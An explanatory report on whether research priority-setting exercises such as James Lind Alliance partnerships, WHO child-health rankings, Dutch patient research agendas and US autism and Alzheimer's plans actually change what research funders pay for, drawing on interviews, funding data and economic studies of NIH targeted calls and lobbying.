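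The federal stimulus package that followed the financial crisis, rather than the first plan, explains part of the early growth. Total funding rose by 84% in the two years after 2008, to $408.6 million, but $59.9 million of the 2010 total was stimulus money. In 2011 funding dropped to $299.9 million. Adjusted for inflation, US autism research has never again had as much funding as in 2010.

A change in who was paying for research may explain much of the shift towards biology. NIH's spending on autism rose from $118 million in 2008 to $285 million in 2020, accounting for 85% of the growth in funding across the field. Over the same period, Autism Speaks cut its research funding from $31 million to $7 million, and the private share of the total fell from 35% to 17%. NIH has always concentrated on basic biomedical science, so biology would have gained from its increased spending even if no funder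 had changed its priorities. Geneticists also linked more genes to autism, which gave biologists more to investigate and may have added to the shift. A third of the biology money in 2020 went to studies of how genes, proteins and other molecules interact.

None of these explanations rules out some influence from the plan, particularly on services, where the timing and type of project both fit the 2017 recommendation. A stronger test would use first-year funding for new projects, about $327 million from 2018 to 2020, and exclude grants that funders had already committed to. An evaluator could classify those projects by one fixed set of rules, include only funders that reported every year, and compare funding for the topics the committee recommended with funding for those it did not. Repeating the analysis for another childhood condition without such a committee would help show whether services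 research was growing more broadly.

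## Interviews and a test with funders

Funding totals can show that money moved, but not why funders moved it. In April and May 2019, Staley and colleagues held telephone interviews with 20 people who between them knew 25 JLA partnerships.

Thirteen of the 20 interviewees had led a partnership. Eight of them came from charities or patient organisations, four from universities and one from a clinical organisation. The others were three patients who had attended a final workshop, three researchers who had worked with a Top 10 without helping to write it, and one manager at a public funder. JLA staff and advisers helped find people from the partnerships, some interviewees suggested others, and the researchers answered an advertisement on social media.

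The sample was not neutral. Staley and Crowe's longer report on the same interviews says that they aimed, among other things, to find examples of success, and that they chose people who seemed likely to have useful lessons. Both also had experience with the method, as Crowe helped to set up the JLA and Staley had worked on several partnerships.

### Researchers who already had a plan

Those ties make the most important finding easier to believe, because supporters of the JLA are unlikely to have hoped for it. Staley and colleagues "heard no reports of researchers changing their research plans" to pick up a priority, or of anyone dropping a subject because it was missing from a list.

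Researchers cited Top 10 lists, sometimes to support work they already wanted to do. One who found a published list while preparing fellowship applications was pleased because "it supported what I was wanting to do already". Another was already working on a subject when a charity named it as its main interest. The leader of one partnership was glad that a funder commissioned work on its second priority, but admitted that the winning team might have been going to do that research anyway and had found a way to "sell it even harder".

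A study like this counts as uptake, but if it would have won its grant without the list, the list had no effect on its funding. If most researchers behave this way, much of the research behind counts such as Tatum's 17% had already been planned.

Broad priorities make this relabelling easy. One partnership leader said it was hard to do research in the field that did not fit one of the ten questions. Some interviewees worried that applicants would present a favourite idea as fitting a broad priority, and the charities that fund research were unsure how reviewers checked such claims. One partnership offered researchers its original survey answers, which could have shown what patients had meant, but no researchers asked to see the answers.

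A list can still change what gets funded when no researcher changes plans, because funders choose among the plans. Suppose a charity receives 40 proposals, ten of which happen to address a listed priority, and can afford eight. Without the list it would have funded two of the ten. With the list as a tie-breaker it funds four. Uptake is four studies and the attributable effect is two, although all 40 applicants proposed exactly what they had always intended to. (Two other proposals lose their grants, which no count of uptake would record.)

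It is unknown whether this happens often. Staley and Crowe say their project could not determine whether relevance to a JLA priority influences funding decisions. Researchers who had cited a Top 10 assumed that doing so helped, but no funder had told them so.

A list may also encourage researchers to persist with a grant application. One researcher kept a printout of the Top 10 beside her while she wrote hers, to remind herself that the work was worth the effort in a field that attracts little money. If she would otherwise have given up, the list caused that application even though the idea was hers.

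### What 20 interviews can miss

Only three of the interviewees were researchers from outside the partnerships, so the study could easily have missed changes of plan even if they were fairly common. In Yoshida's survey of authors who had published on WHO priorities, about 16% said the exercise had influenced their proposal or their plans for one. If the true share among researchers who use JLA lists were also 16%, three picked at random would all report no influence 59% of the time (0.84³), so the two findings are compatible.

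The evidence covers a little more than three people, since the partnership leaders also knew what others in their fields were doing and some did research themselves. But leaders would probably hear more from researchers who cited the list than from those who changed direction without saying so. Some leaders thought that junior researchers applying for fellowships or doctoral funding were the most open to patients' questions, which makes sense because a student choosing a first project has no established programme to abandon. An interviewer who asks whether people changed their plans could miss this effect.

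The longer report also contains two near-exceptions. Noémi Roy, a haematologist who led a partnership on rare inherited anaemias, described using its questions to drive research on fatigue, which patients wanted studied and few people were studying. Roy was already interested in patients' quality of life, so this was more a change of emphasis than of direction. The leader of the Lyme disease partnership said that researchers abroad had adopted its priorities and started some projects.

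Roy's case suggests that helping to make a list may affect a researcher more than reading one. If so, the JLA's rule against purely academic researchers keeps them out of the discussions most likely to change their minds.

### Why some priorities stalled and others advanced

Lyme disease is an infection spread by ticks. The field is bitterly divided over patients who have lasting symptoms but negative blood tests. Many patients believe that the tests miss the disease, while clinicians tend to look for another cause. The patient group Lyme Disease Action started a partnership partly to get clinicians to acknowledge the uncertainty. It could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and its leader said some of them felt that the exercise "shouldn't even be happening".

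The list came out in 2012 but was not presented at a UK professional meeting until five years later, and the patient group was not invited. By 2019 no UK research had addressed any of the priorities. The people who would have had to do the research had rejected the exercise before it began, and running the ranking well could not make up for that.

Cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection, had a different problem. It can complicate many other conditions, so no charity regards it as its own. Kim Thomas, a dermatology researcher who led the 2017 partnership, said that too few people were "willing to keep it up in the air". She had also led a partnership on eczema, which had the support of a patient society, and saw a clear contrast. Because she led both, the difference is probably partly due to that support, though eczema is also a much more familiar research subject. The cellulitis list was only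 two years old at the time of the interviews, which is too early to call it a failure.

Promoting a finished list takes a good deal of work. One leader thought it needed somebody to treat it as "their baby" for at least two years, going to conferences and patient events and chasing funders. Another suggested keeping a part-time post for at least six more months. Most budgets end with the workshop, and by then the steering group is often exhausted. Promotion also takes different skills, and someone who can run a fair survey may not know how to lobby a research council.

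A funder who wants to address a priority can still misstate the research question. The funder whose badly worded call drew no proposals had not spoken to anyone from the partnership before issuing it. In a count of funded studies, that priority looks the same as one that every funder ignored, although the remedy would have been to talk to the partnership rather than to provide more money.

Misreading can also lead to research on the wrong subject. A partnership on young people's mental health asked how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. Funders repeatedly misread this as a question about how parents' own mental illness affects their children, a subject that already has a large literature. A grant for another such study might well have been counted as a success for the priority list.

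After the childhood disability partnership set its priorities, parents caught such an error in time. One priority was how to improve continence in disabled children. NIHR responded with a commissioned call for a review of the evidence and a survey of current NHS practice. Parents helping a research team prepare its bid pointed out that a survey of professionals would miss what families were doing themselves. The team added families to the survey and won the grant, and two of the parents became co-investigators.

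This is one of the better cases for attributing an effect to a priority-setting exercise, because NIHR named the subject in response to the list. The attribution is still uncertain, since the leader of the partnership already worked in the field and led the bid. But the parents clearly changed the study, and counting funded projects would miss that change because the total would be the same with or without their correction.

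The multiple sclerosis (MS) list had a strong sponsor in the MS Society. One of its priorities, set in 2013, concerned the best early treatment, and the charity knew of one researcher who was interested but wanted help from people with other skills. It paid for a literature review and set up a working group, which then designed a trial. The group's UK funding application failed, but a revised version with American colleagues won about $10 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US funder. The researcher's interest came first here too, but it seems doubtful that it would have led to an international trial without the charity's work. Nobody can say whether the charity would have done that work without a Top 10.

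### How British funders saw the lists

The funding manager whom Staley and Crowe interviewed did not think a public funder had a duty to follow JLA lists. The manager saw the lists as one source of ideas among several and said the organisation answered to many other people. The manager also said that the answer to who should fund a piece of research was "often that's not us", and that some priorities would need an enormous and expensive project while others did not suit a controlled trial.

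One partnership leader recalled a senior manager at a funder saying that the funder did not have to take any notice of the partnerships. Another mentioned a Top 10 to a senior member of a funder's staff, who claimed never to have seen it, although the leader had sent it twice.

Inviting funders to steering groups or workshops did not solve the problem. The person who attends may have no say over the budget, and the funding manager found it more useful to meet the partnership's experts afterwards, when they could explain what each question meant. Several leaders concluded that a list has the best chance if it suits a funder's existing strategy, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change that strategy.

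Charities that had run their own partnerships were more responsive, but none of those interviewed funded JLA priorities exclusively. They did not want to reject an excellent project for falling outside the Top 10. One university-based leader added that patients would never think to ask some basic science questions that could be essential to medical progress.

The best testimony that an exercise changed a funding decision again comes from the MS Society. It put just over £1 million towards the roughly £5 million cost of a trial of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, for progressive MS. Susan Kohlhaas, its executive director of research, said that such an investment would have been very hard to justify if the subject had not been a top priority. Kohlhaas was speaking for a charity that had led the partnership and wanted it to have mattered, but most evaluations have no account from a funder of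 how a list affected a particular sum of money.

### WHO's meeting with 16 funders

WHO had tried to measure funders' preferences ten years earlier. Its 2007–2008 CHNRI exercises had ranked research on five causes of child death, and the organisers wondered whether to add a criterion for how likely a research question was to attract funding. They invited 40 representatives of funding organisations to Geneva in March 2009. Sixteen took part, on condition of anonymity, and their answers did not bind their employers.

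In the test described by Rudan and colleagues, WHO staff presented the top ten questions for each cause of death. These 50 questions were roughly the best-scoring 5% of the ideas that experts had assessed. Each representative ranked the ten questions for each cause by how likely their organisation was to fund them under its current policies. The representatives also divided a notional $100 among the questions, apparently $100 for each cause, since an even split would have given every question $10.

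The average sums ranged from $2.50 to $20.10. Four questions stood out:

- how well community health workers can assess, refer and treat children with acute respiratory infections
- what stops people from using oral rehydration therapy properly
- which ways of promoting breastfeeding, handwashing and other home care practices work, and at what cost
- whether routine home visits to newborns are feasible, effective and affordable

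All four are about delivering known care. The exercises were aimed at results by 2015, which gave such questions an advantage from the start, so this does not prove a general preference for delivery research.

The averages of 16 people's answers would differ between questions even if the group had no shared preferences. Rudan and colleagues treat the differences as substantial because equally attractive questions would all have received $10. But the average ranks ran from 3.7 to 7.2, close to the range of about 3.9 to 7.1 expected for the 50 averages if 16 people had put the questions in random order. The dollar amounts are harder to judge, but if each person had split the $100 evenly among three questions picked at random, the averages would typically run from about $2 to $19.

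So the test gives little evidence that funders agreed on which questions to support, and another 16 funders might have picked a different four. Each may have had firm preferences that differed from the others', which would fit the next day's discussion.

That discussion was the more useful part of the meeting. The funders cared about the standard CHNRI criteria, but they also wanted specific ideas, novelty, value for money, internationally competitive research teams, links to wider social concerns and a good fit with what they had already funded.

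The difference arises because experts score a question on its own, before it has a team or a budget, while a funder has to choose a specific proposal, with a price and named researchers, to add to its existing commitments. A question can deserve its 90% score and still be a poor choice for a funder that supported two similar studies last year.

Funders also want different things, so no single "fundability" score could represent all of them. Ministries and international organisations seemed more interested in affordability and local research capacity. Companies may want patents, and some non-profit organisations may want attention for their cause.

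Funders were asked what they would support under their existing policies, so the test measured how well the questions fitted plans already in place, not whether seeing WHO's list changed those plans. It also may not have predicted funding very well. The question about home care practices seems to be the same one that ranked first on the newborn infection list, and Yoshida later found only one paper on that question.

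Adding fundability as a criterion would probably have raised uptake by moving the list towards what funders already wanted. The list would then have looked more influential but had less room to change what got funded.

### Patients' research agendas in the Netherlands

Dutch researchers have studied more systematically what funders do with a list of priorities after commissioning it. *Research agendas involving patients* (Pittens, Elberse and colleagues, 2014) examined nine agendas drawn up between 2003 and 2009 using the Dialogue Model. In this method, patients, researchers and health professionals give their priorities separately, then combine them in a joint discussion. The team read the documents and held 54 interviews with people from funding agencies, patient organisations and research groups.

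Disease charities commissioned six of the agendas. ZonMw, the government's health research funding agency, commissioned the other three.

| Research agenda | Commissioned by | What the funder did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and chronic obstructive lung disease | Lung Foundation, with ZonMw | Ran a funding programme on its topics, 2005–2008 |
| Revised and wider lung disease agenda | Lung Foundation | Ran a new programme, 2009–2013 |
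| Kidney failure | Kidney Foundation | Added topics to existing programmes and created one on self-management |
| Diabetes | Diabetes Foundation | Created a separate programme called "Voice of the patient" |
| Burns | Burns Foundation | Put the topics into its funding programme |
| Congenital heart disease | Heart Foundation | Issued calls for proposals in 2008 and 2012 |
| Spinal cord injury | ZonMw | Created no programme, but funded one topic |
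| Intellectual disabilities | ZonMw | Created no programme |
| Neuromuscular disease | ZonMw | Created no programme, but funded one topic |

All six charities' agendas entered their funding policies, but none of ZonMw's three did. Pittens and colleagues explain that the ZonMw officials who commissioned an agenda did not necessarily decide what went into the related research programme. For intellectual disabilities, ZonMw had settled the programme before the agenda was ready. That agenda was also mostly about care and taking part in society, while the programme was biomedical. The charities were smaller, with fewer layers of management, and could adjust more easily.

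ZonMw itself paid for the evaluation, which makes the unflattering result more credible. But several evaluators had helped develop the Dialogue Model or run the projects, so they had reasons to look for the fault in what happened afterwards. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of a funder's size from that of its mission.

The two topics that ZonMw did fund fit the British interviews well. Patients had asked for them, but they advanced because researchers who had taken part in those projects also considered them important and got them into a programme.

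Entering a funding policy also does not mean that a study was funded, so "six out of nine" is not a rate of uptake. Most of the funders never checked which of their listed topics the grants had covered. Funders that described their themes broadly left researchers room to propose work they were already doing, and only the diabetes programme kept patients' topics separate from researchers'.

The Burns Foundation did check, and found that it had received no proposals on the itching of scars, although patients had given the topic high priority and researchers agreed that it mattered. It then looked for research groups willing to study it. The foundation had set money aside for its agenda in advance, and it noticed that researchers began to submit proposals on patients' topics only after a few years. This is the best sign in either country that researchers will eventually take up such topics,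 and it suggests that checking after one or two years would be too soon. Some of those proposals may have been old plans relabelled to fit the agenda, but nobody seems to have examined this.

Funders and researchers who had helped to set an agenda generally valued patients' views more than those who first saw the agenda later. A companion article on the same nine projects, *Patient involvement in research programming and implementation*, therefore recommends that organisers identify each topic's intended users and champions before the agenda is finished.

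Later Dutch research provides less evidence about funding. *Patient participation in research funding* (Den Oudendammer, Noordhoek and colleagues, 2019) studied 19 Dutch health funds, which together spent about €200 million on research in 2016. Ten involved patients in choosing what research to focus on. One fund described in the article pays only for research within the top five topics on its agenda, a much stricter rule than any of the British charities had adopted. This rule guarantees that funded research formally matches the agenda, but how much it changes what gets funded depends on how broad the five topics are.

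For *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (2020), Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues interviewed 30 people involved in a Dutch JLA project on juvenile arthritis. They mainly studied how the group reached its Top 10, including who took part, what roles they had and how they made decisions. They argue that uncertainties in this process may influence which priorities emerge. If a different group could have produced a different list, a funder has some reason to treat the list as advice rather than instruction.

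Groot, Haveman and colleagues (2022), in *What Patients Prioritize for Research to Improve Their Lives*, are more critical of the people who receive such advice. Over eight years they gathered the experiences of 404 patients and discussed the results with 367 professionals, officials and funders. Patients' main concerns included support from peers or assistance dogs, and abuse by people they depended on. Groot and colleagues found that others dismissed these priorities too easily. The team included patients and was campaigning for the agenda, so it was not impartial about whether a refusal was fair. But the subjects cut across diagnoses, so they face the same difficulty as cellulitis in a system where most charities focus on one disease.

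### Networks, confidence and guidelines

Defenders of priority-setting exercises reply that funding is too narrow a test. Staley and colleagues found many effects beyond funding. Clinicians said that hearing from patients had changed how they practised. Fight for Sight, a British eye research charity, had two partner organisations before its priority-setting partnership and 23 in the year before the interviews. The tinnitus partnership found there was no guideline for treating children, and people who had met through it wrote one at almost no cost.

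One patient, Irenie Ekkeshis, had lost the sight in one eye to an infection linked to contact lenses and water. Taking part in a workshop gave Ekkeshis the confidence to start a campaign. The campaign led to more prominent warnings and changes in lens packaging, which may have helped patients more than many research grants do.

These benefits are real, and a charity deciding whether to run a partnership should count them. It should also ask whether a conference or a campaign would have brought the same people together for less money. But the benefits don't show whether priority-setting changes what gets funded. The tinnitus guideline used existing evidence and the warning on lens packets needed no new study, so an exercise could achieve all this without changing any research grants.

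Priority-setting exercises do affect funding when the network involved goes on to raise or spend money. Four sight-loss charities that had worked together on the eye partnership agreed to pursue its top priority on macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and paid for a small team to work on it. Another charity said its partnership had helped a ten-year fundraising programme, because it could tell donors that patients had chosen the research. If those donors gave money that would not otherwise have gone to research, the list of priorities increased total research funding. An analysis of each topic's share of funding could miss that increase, because the shares might stay the same while the total grew.

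## Targeted calls, earmarks and tracked plans

Most of the lists described so far came without money, and nobody had to report what became of them. Other priorities come with funding, a reporting requirement, or both. A funder can set money aside for a topic, a legislature can press a funder to support it, or a government can adopt a research plan and publish estimates of what the plan needs each year. Economists have studied the first two routes closely in the United States, because NIH runs open competitions alongside calls on topics it has chosen. Few of those topics came from formal priority-setting exercises, but the studies give an idea of what a list could achieve if it had a budget.

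### The price of a change of subject

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how far scientists will change direction in exchange for money. NIH regularly issues requests for applications, each setting aside roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers paired each request with about 140,000 scientists who might have applied, giving more than 20 million pairs, and examined what predicted an application. Scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800.

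The analysis needs a measure of how far each call lies from a scientist's past work. Myers used a formula that scores two documents by the topics they share:

similarity = the sum, over all topics, of (weight in document A × weight in document B)

weight of a topic = how strongly the document uses it × √(1 ÷ the share of all documents that mention it)

Rare topics therefore count for much more than common ones. If two documents each use a topic with a strength of 1, that topic adds 25 to their score when one document in 25 mentions it, and 2,500 when only one in 2,500 does. A call for Zika vaccines would score much closer to a scientist who had published on Zika than to one who had published on other vaccines.

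Moving a scientist by one standard deviation on this scale takes about a fourfold increase in expected funding, even though the distance is small. Myers's online appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A closely related next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a typical one would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. These two possible next projects are one standard deviation apart, although most outsiders would call both monkey vaccine research.

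The abstract of an earlier version, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year. If that increase quadruples the original sum, the original is about $333,000 a year and the new sum is about $1.33 million.

These are expected sums, the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a 20% chance of a $2 million grant has an expected sum of $400,000. To make a call one standard deviation further away equally attractive, NIH would have to raise that to $1.6 million. It could offer $8 million at the same odds, or keep the grant at $2 million and fund four times as many applicants, giving each an 80% chance. For a larger move, which *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes as a 30% change in a scientist's work, the expected sum is roughly $4 million, more than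 any of NIH's common grants.

The factor of four is approximate. Similarity affects the decision to apply three to six times as much as money does in the appendix's alternative versions that allow for competition and measure both in standard deviations. Interest also drops very quickly as similarity falls. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

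NIH pays far less than that. Grants from its targeted calls were about 9% larger in their first year than open grants in the same research area and year. Among scientists who had won both kinds, the difference was about 22%. Premiums of that size can't persuade many scientists to move far from their usual subject, so the calls must mostly attract those whose work is already close to the topic.

A funder doesn't necessarily have to spend $4 million on every priority it wants studied. That figure describes a typical scientist, while a call needs only a few good teams from a very large pool, and some scientists will already have been thinking of changing subject. Those scientists are cheap to recruit because they might have taken up the topic without the call, which also makes them poor evidence of its influence.

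How NIH chooses its topics also affects the estimate. Staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where NIH has no active grants. Scientists may have left those areas alone because the work looked unpromising, and that reluctance is hard to separate fully from the cost of changing subject. It might cost less to draw researchers to a patient priority that they had overlooked but would find interesting.

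### What scientists did with the money

Myers also used the way NIH awards money to compare winners of targeted grants with losers. Panels of scientists score proposals by field, but the money comes from institutes that each cover certain diseases. A proposal can therefore be rejected while another with an equally good score is funded, because the first one's institute had a tighter budget that year. The loser's later work gives some idea of what the winner would have done without the grant.

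Funded applicants published more than unfunded ones, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. This comparison is much better evidence of an attributable effect than any count of studies on a listed priority, because it includes an estimate of what would have happened without the funding. The data cover 4,949 applications to targeted calls and, for comparison, 29,488 open applications.

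Both differences faded after four to five years. That may be long enough if a priority needs one trial, but not if it needs a research field that lasts 15 years. Comparing winners and losers also can't show the effect on research as a whole. If NIH takes $3 million from its open competition to pay for a call, other scientists have $3 million less for other research.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether targeted research is worse. Myers found that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that pushing researchers out of familiar areas could make their publications less influential, and supports giving the money to people who already work on the topic. Both could be right, since a call might attract a strong scientist who then does slightly less influential work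 than usual. But citations are an odd way to judge research on patients' priorities, because a trial that settles which cream relieves itching could be very useful and rarely cited.

Funding researchers already in the field is good advice where such researchers exist and lack money. Some priorities have almost no one working on them, as the Dutch Burns Foundation found with itching scars. In such cases a funder has to pay established researchers to move into the field, or train new ones.

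Training new researchers to work on a neglected priority also takes time. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large US university. Students who enrolled in a subject further from their previous degree took longer to finish. At any given point, they were about 11% less likely to graduate than students who had stayed closer, but their publication and citation counts were similar. If the same holds for smaller changes of topic, new researchers can do good work on a neglected priority, but the funder should expect to support them for longer.

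Funders seldom pay for scientists to refocus their laboratories, and Myers knew of no grant for that purpose. The Good Science Project, a US group that wants to reform science funding, points to one related NIH scheme but says its $40,000 awards are too small to persuade established scientists, who often hold grants worth millions.

### Lobbying as a rival route

Patient groups in the United States can also ask Congress for research on their disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, members of Congress give NIH direction through the reports that accompany spending bills. They usually don't set a sum for a particular disease in the NIH budget itself. A report passage that urges NIH to support research on a named disease or field is called a soft earmark, and NIH can respond to it as it sees fit.

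Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science*, tested whether these requests bring in money. They followed 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 and recorded, for each disease and year, how much interest groups spent on lobbying and how many soft earmarks and how much new NIH funding the disease received. They compared each disease with itself in other years, after removing changes that affected all diseases at once. A disease that always has a rich charity and a large research budget therefore doesn't count as evidence that lobbying works, because the test requires funding to rise after that disease's own earmarks do.

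They found a link at each of two steps. More lobbying in one year went with more earmarks in the next. By the estimates in Hegde and Sampat's online appendix, a group that doubled its lobbying could expect about 0.17 more earmarks, or one more for every six groups that did so. More earmarks then went with more money a year later, but mainly through grants where NIH had asked for work on a topic:

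| Type of NIH grant | Link with the previous year's earmarks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Solicited by NIH on a topic | 0.165 | 0.060 |
| Proposed by researchers on their own initiative | 0.047 | 0.043 |

Hegde and Sampat conclude that only the special grants respond to earmarks, because the first estimate is clearly above zero and the second isn't. That is a little too firm, since the gap between the two estimates (0.118) could be due to chance if their errors are independent. Hegde and Sampat's explanation is still sensible. NIH staff decide the subject of a call, while peer reviewers who score unsolicited proposals have little reason to care what a congressional report requested. Lobbying had no visible link with funding beyond its link with earmarks.

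Lobbying and earmarks have a modest total effect. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* attributes 3–15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases to them.

Comparing a disease with itself doesn't rule out every other explanation. In 1999, scientists found the genetic cause of Rett syndrome, a disorder of brain development. Such a discovery can bring a charity new donors, interest a politician and give researchers something to propose, all within a year or two. Funding would then rise after lobbying even if the lobbying had no effect. Hegde and Sampat adjusted for deaths, publications and earlier grants, which should account for part of this. Their evidence is therefore weaker than Myers's comparison of winners with losers, but far stronger than a rise in spending after a list appears.

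NIH can also dilute what Congress asks for. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, a congressional report included a request for research on the virus. NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for countermeasures against a long list of dangerous microbes. Staff told Myers that they rarely devote a call to a single topic.

Hegde and Sampat found that groups lobbied more as deaths from their disease rose, and that lobbying was more likely to be associated with new funding where science had recently advanced. Lobbying may therefore give politicians useful information, although critics say it steers money to the diseases with the best-connected charities. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, which covers 53 diseases over 19 years, finds that advocacy also changed how officials thought about the whole budget, for instance by promoting measures that let them compare one disease with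 another. A study that measures only the benefit to each lobbying group would miss this change.

Lobbying leaves out conditions that nobody campaigns for, as happened with cellulitis in Britain. It also mostly promotes research on a disease as a whole, not on specific questions. A campaign for more tinnitus research need not specify whether the money should go to hearing aids or brain scans, and a ranked list of questions could help to settle that. A charity with both a list and a lobbyist is therefore better placed than one with either alone, but it is also harder to evaluate, because both the list and the lobbying will look successful if funding rises.

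### NIHR's standing call for JLA priorities

In Britain, NIHR has a rolling call for studies of priorities that JLA partnerships have already published. Programmes reopen the call from one funding round to the next, giving these priorities a regular route to funding. It was running by about 2022, when *NIHR funding opportunities* listed a call for the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation programme, and Fuse's *Funding opportunities* (2026) still listed one in July 2026.

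At least seven NIHR programmes have taken part:

- Health Technology Assessment, which invites outline applications through its commissioned stream, according to Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)*
- Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation and Public Health Research, both in CATCH's *Latest NIHR funding opportunities* (2024)
- Health and Social Care Delivery Research, in the listing by Fuse
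- the social care programme, in NIHR's *Research Programme for Social Care Competition 3* (2024)
- Research for Patient Benefit, in NIHR's *Research for Patient Benefit March 2025* (2025)
- Programme Grants for Applied Research, in the October 2025 notice from Health and Care Research Wales

Dementia Researcher's *Programme Development Grants* describes another scheme, this one for preparatory work. Such work matters because many priorities stall for lack of the early studies that a large trial needs.

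Applicants must propose a study that addresses a priority from any JLA partnership, follow NIHR's specification for the call, and stay within the programme's remit. Individual programmes can add conditions. For example, the October 2025 Programme Grants call also required the work to fit a funding opportunity for under-represented disciplines and specialisms.

NIHR describes several of these calls as commissioned, but they leave applicants far more choice than an ordinary commissioned brief. More than 200 partnerships have each set about ten priorities, so roughly 2,000 topics are eligible, many of them broad. A researcher with a finished plan has a good chance of finding a priority that fits it, and the researchers Staley and colleagues interviewed tended to use the lists this way. The advantage is that the funder doesn't have to turn each priority into a research question, so it avoids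 failures like the badly worded call that nobody could answer.

NIHR can narrow the choice by highlighting particular priorities. Its Health Technology Assessment notice, for example, has a section on extra priorities in palliative and end-of-life care, where the charity Marie Curie led an update of the JLA list in 2025. Researchers can see what NIHR wants more clearly from such a section than from a general invitation to consult 200 lists.

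A call's effect on funding depends a lot on whether the programme reserves money for it. NIH requests for applications come with set-aside funds, while most of its programme announcements only invite work on a topic. Myers left these announcements out of the analysis. If JLA proposals compete for the same budget as all other proposals, the rolling call may do little more than label them.

NIHR doesn't seem to have published how many applications the call has attracted or funded. Suppose 20 of 100 applications under the call were funded, and researcher-led proposals to the same programmes also had a 20% success rate. Citing a priority would then have given applicants no obvious edge, although the call might still have prompted some of them to apply. NIHR could examine that by checking applicants' earlier publications. If nearly all of them were already working on the priority they named, the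 call probably redistributed money among teams more than it drew researchers to new topics.

### The US plan for Alzheimer's disease

The national plan for Alzheimer's research is the most complete attempt to turn priorities into funding. Experts recommend what to study at summits held every few years. NIH turns their advice into milestones with target dates, and a public database sorts the resulting grants by topic. The autism committee's plan had some of these features, but Congress also gives Alzheimer's research unusual attention.

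Each year NIH estimates how much more money it needs for research on Alzheimer's and related dementias. Other parts of the government can normally cut a federal agency's request, but this estimate goes to the president and then to Congress unchanged, so people call it a bypass budget, as NIH's *Bypass Budget Proposal Archive* explains. NIH (2015) presented the first one in July 2015, for the 2017 budget. The aim was to be able to treat and prevent the disease effectively by 2025.

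NIH funding for Alzheimer's research now exceeds $3.9 billion a year, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, a lobbying group. The grant-writing company Granted AI reports that NIH requested an extra $113 million in its estimate for 2026 and Congress added $100 million, or 88% of the request. Judging by that year alone, Congress might seem to give scientists roughly what they ask for.

Alzheimer's Impact Movement cites a new estimate of $187.21 million, apparently for the next year, 2027. UsAgainstAlzheimer's reported in its *Statement on the House FY2027 Labor-HHS Appropriations Bill* that the House of Representatives' bill offered an extra $25 million, about 13% of the request. The procedure was the same in both years and the request had grown by two-thirds, so something else must explain the smaller offer, such as a tighter budget or a change in Congress's priorities.

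Even so, Alzheimer's research has done fairly well politically. In April 2026 UsAgainstAlzheimer's protested against the president's proposed cuts to NIH in *FY27 Budget Proposal Puts Progress Against Alzheimer's at Risk* (2026). In November a Senate committee released a bill that would cut the health department's overall budget but increase funding for several Alzheimer's programmes, according to the LEAD Coalition's *November 2026 News* (2026). The plan may have helped to protect these programmes, as may campaigning by groups such as UsAgainstAlzheimer's and the LEAD Coalition.

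Campaigning for Alzheimer's research is also older than the plan, since the Alzheimer's Association is on Hegde and Sampat's list of groups that lobbied between 1998 and 2008. An evaluator cannot treat the plan and the lobbying as independent, because the estimate probably works partly by helping lobbyists. They can quote to the nearest $10,000 what NIH's own scientists say they need, which is a better argument than merely asking for more.

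As with autism research, the plan's influence is more likely to show in how NIH divides the money than in how much there is. If the plan had an effect, the share of new grants going to recommended topics would rise compared with the share going to topics that the same experts had considered and left out.

The public database makes that comparison possible, which is an advantage over most priority-setting exercises. Someone still has to make the comparison, though, because NIH can report a milestone as achieved even if the plan had no effect. This could happen if experts set a milestone for work that several laboratories had already started.

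### How the evidence compares

| Route | Comparison available | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted NIH calls | Winners against losers with equally good proposals | Whether the money displaced other useful work |
| Lobbying and soft earmarks | Each disease against itself in other years | Events that raised lobbying and funding together |
| NIHR's rolling call | None published | Whether applicants had the same plans already |
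| Alzheimer's plan | None for the plan by itself | Whether lobbying and Congress explain the growth |

The evidence on NIH calls is the strongest, but it concerns the effect of winning a grant, not of putting a topic on a list. The lobbying study helps connect the two because earmarks appear to work through solicited grants. Someone asks for research on a topic, the funder issues a call, and the scientists who win do work they would not otherwise have done. A priority-setting exercise that ends with a published list completes only the first step.

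The initiatives in the two weaker rows have not necessarily failed. NIHR's call may be changing a good deal of research, and the Alzheimer's plan may have kept billions of dollars from going to fashionable but less useful work. Both organisations hold the records an evaluator would need to check this.

### Money for topics on no list

One argument against spending a whole budget on calls, even if they work, is that research can be useful outside the area the funder intended. Simvastatin, which the MS Society helped to test for progressive MS, is a cholesterol drug. A funder that supports only the topics on a list for one disease may reject work from other fields that would have helped patients with that disease.

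Lists also go out of date. Someone setting research priorities in 2014 would probably not have ranked Zika highly, but two years later it was an emergency. Moving researchers away from unlisted topics also costs money, as Myers found, and those researchers leave behind work they already knew how to do.

But open competitions have gaps too. Thomas Insel, when director of NIH's mental health institute, said the institute used calls for neglected fields and for risky ideas that "may suffer in peer review" if scientists submitted them unprompted. Chalmers and colleagues found similar gaps where British funders relied on researchers' proposals, and these gaps would return if researchers chose all the topics.

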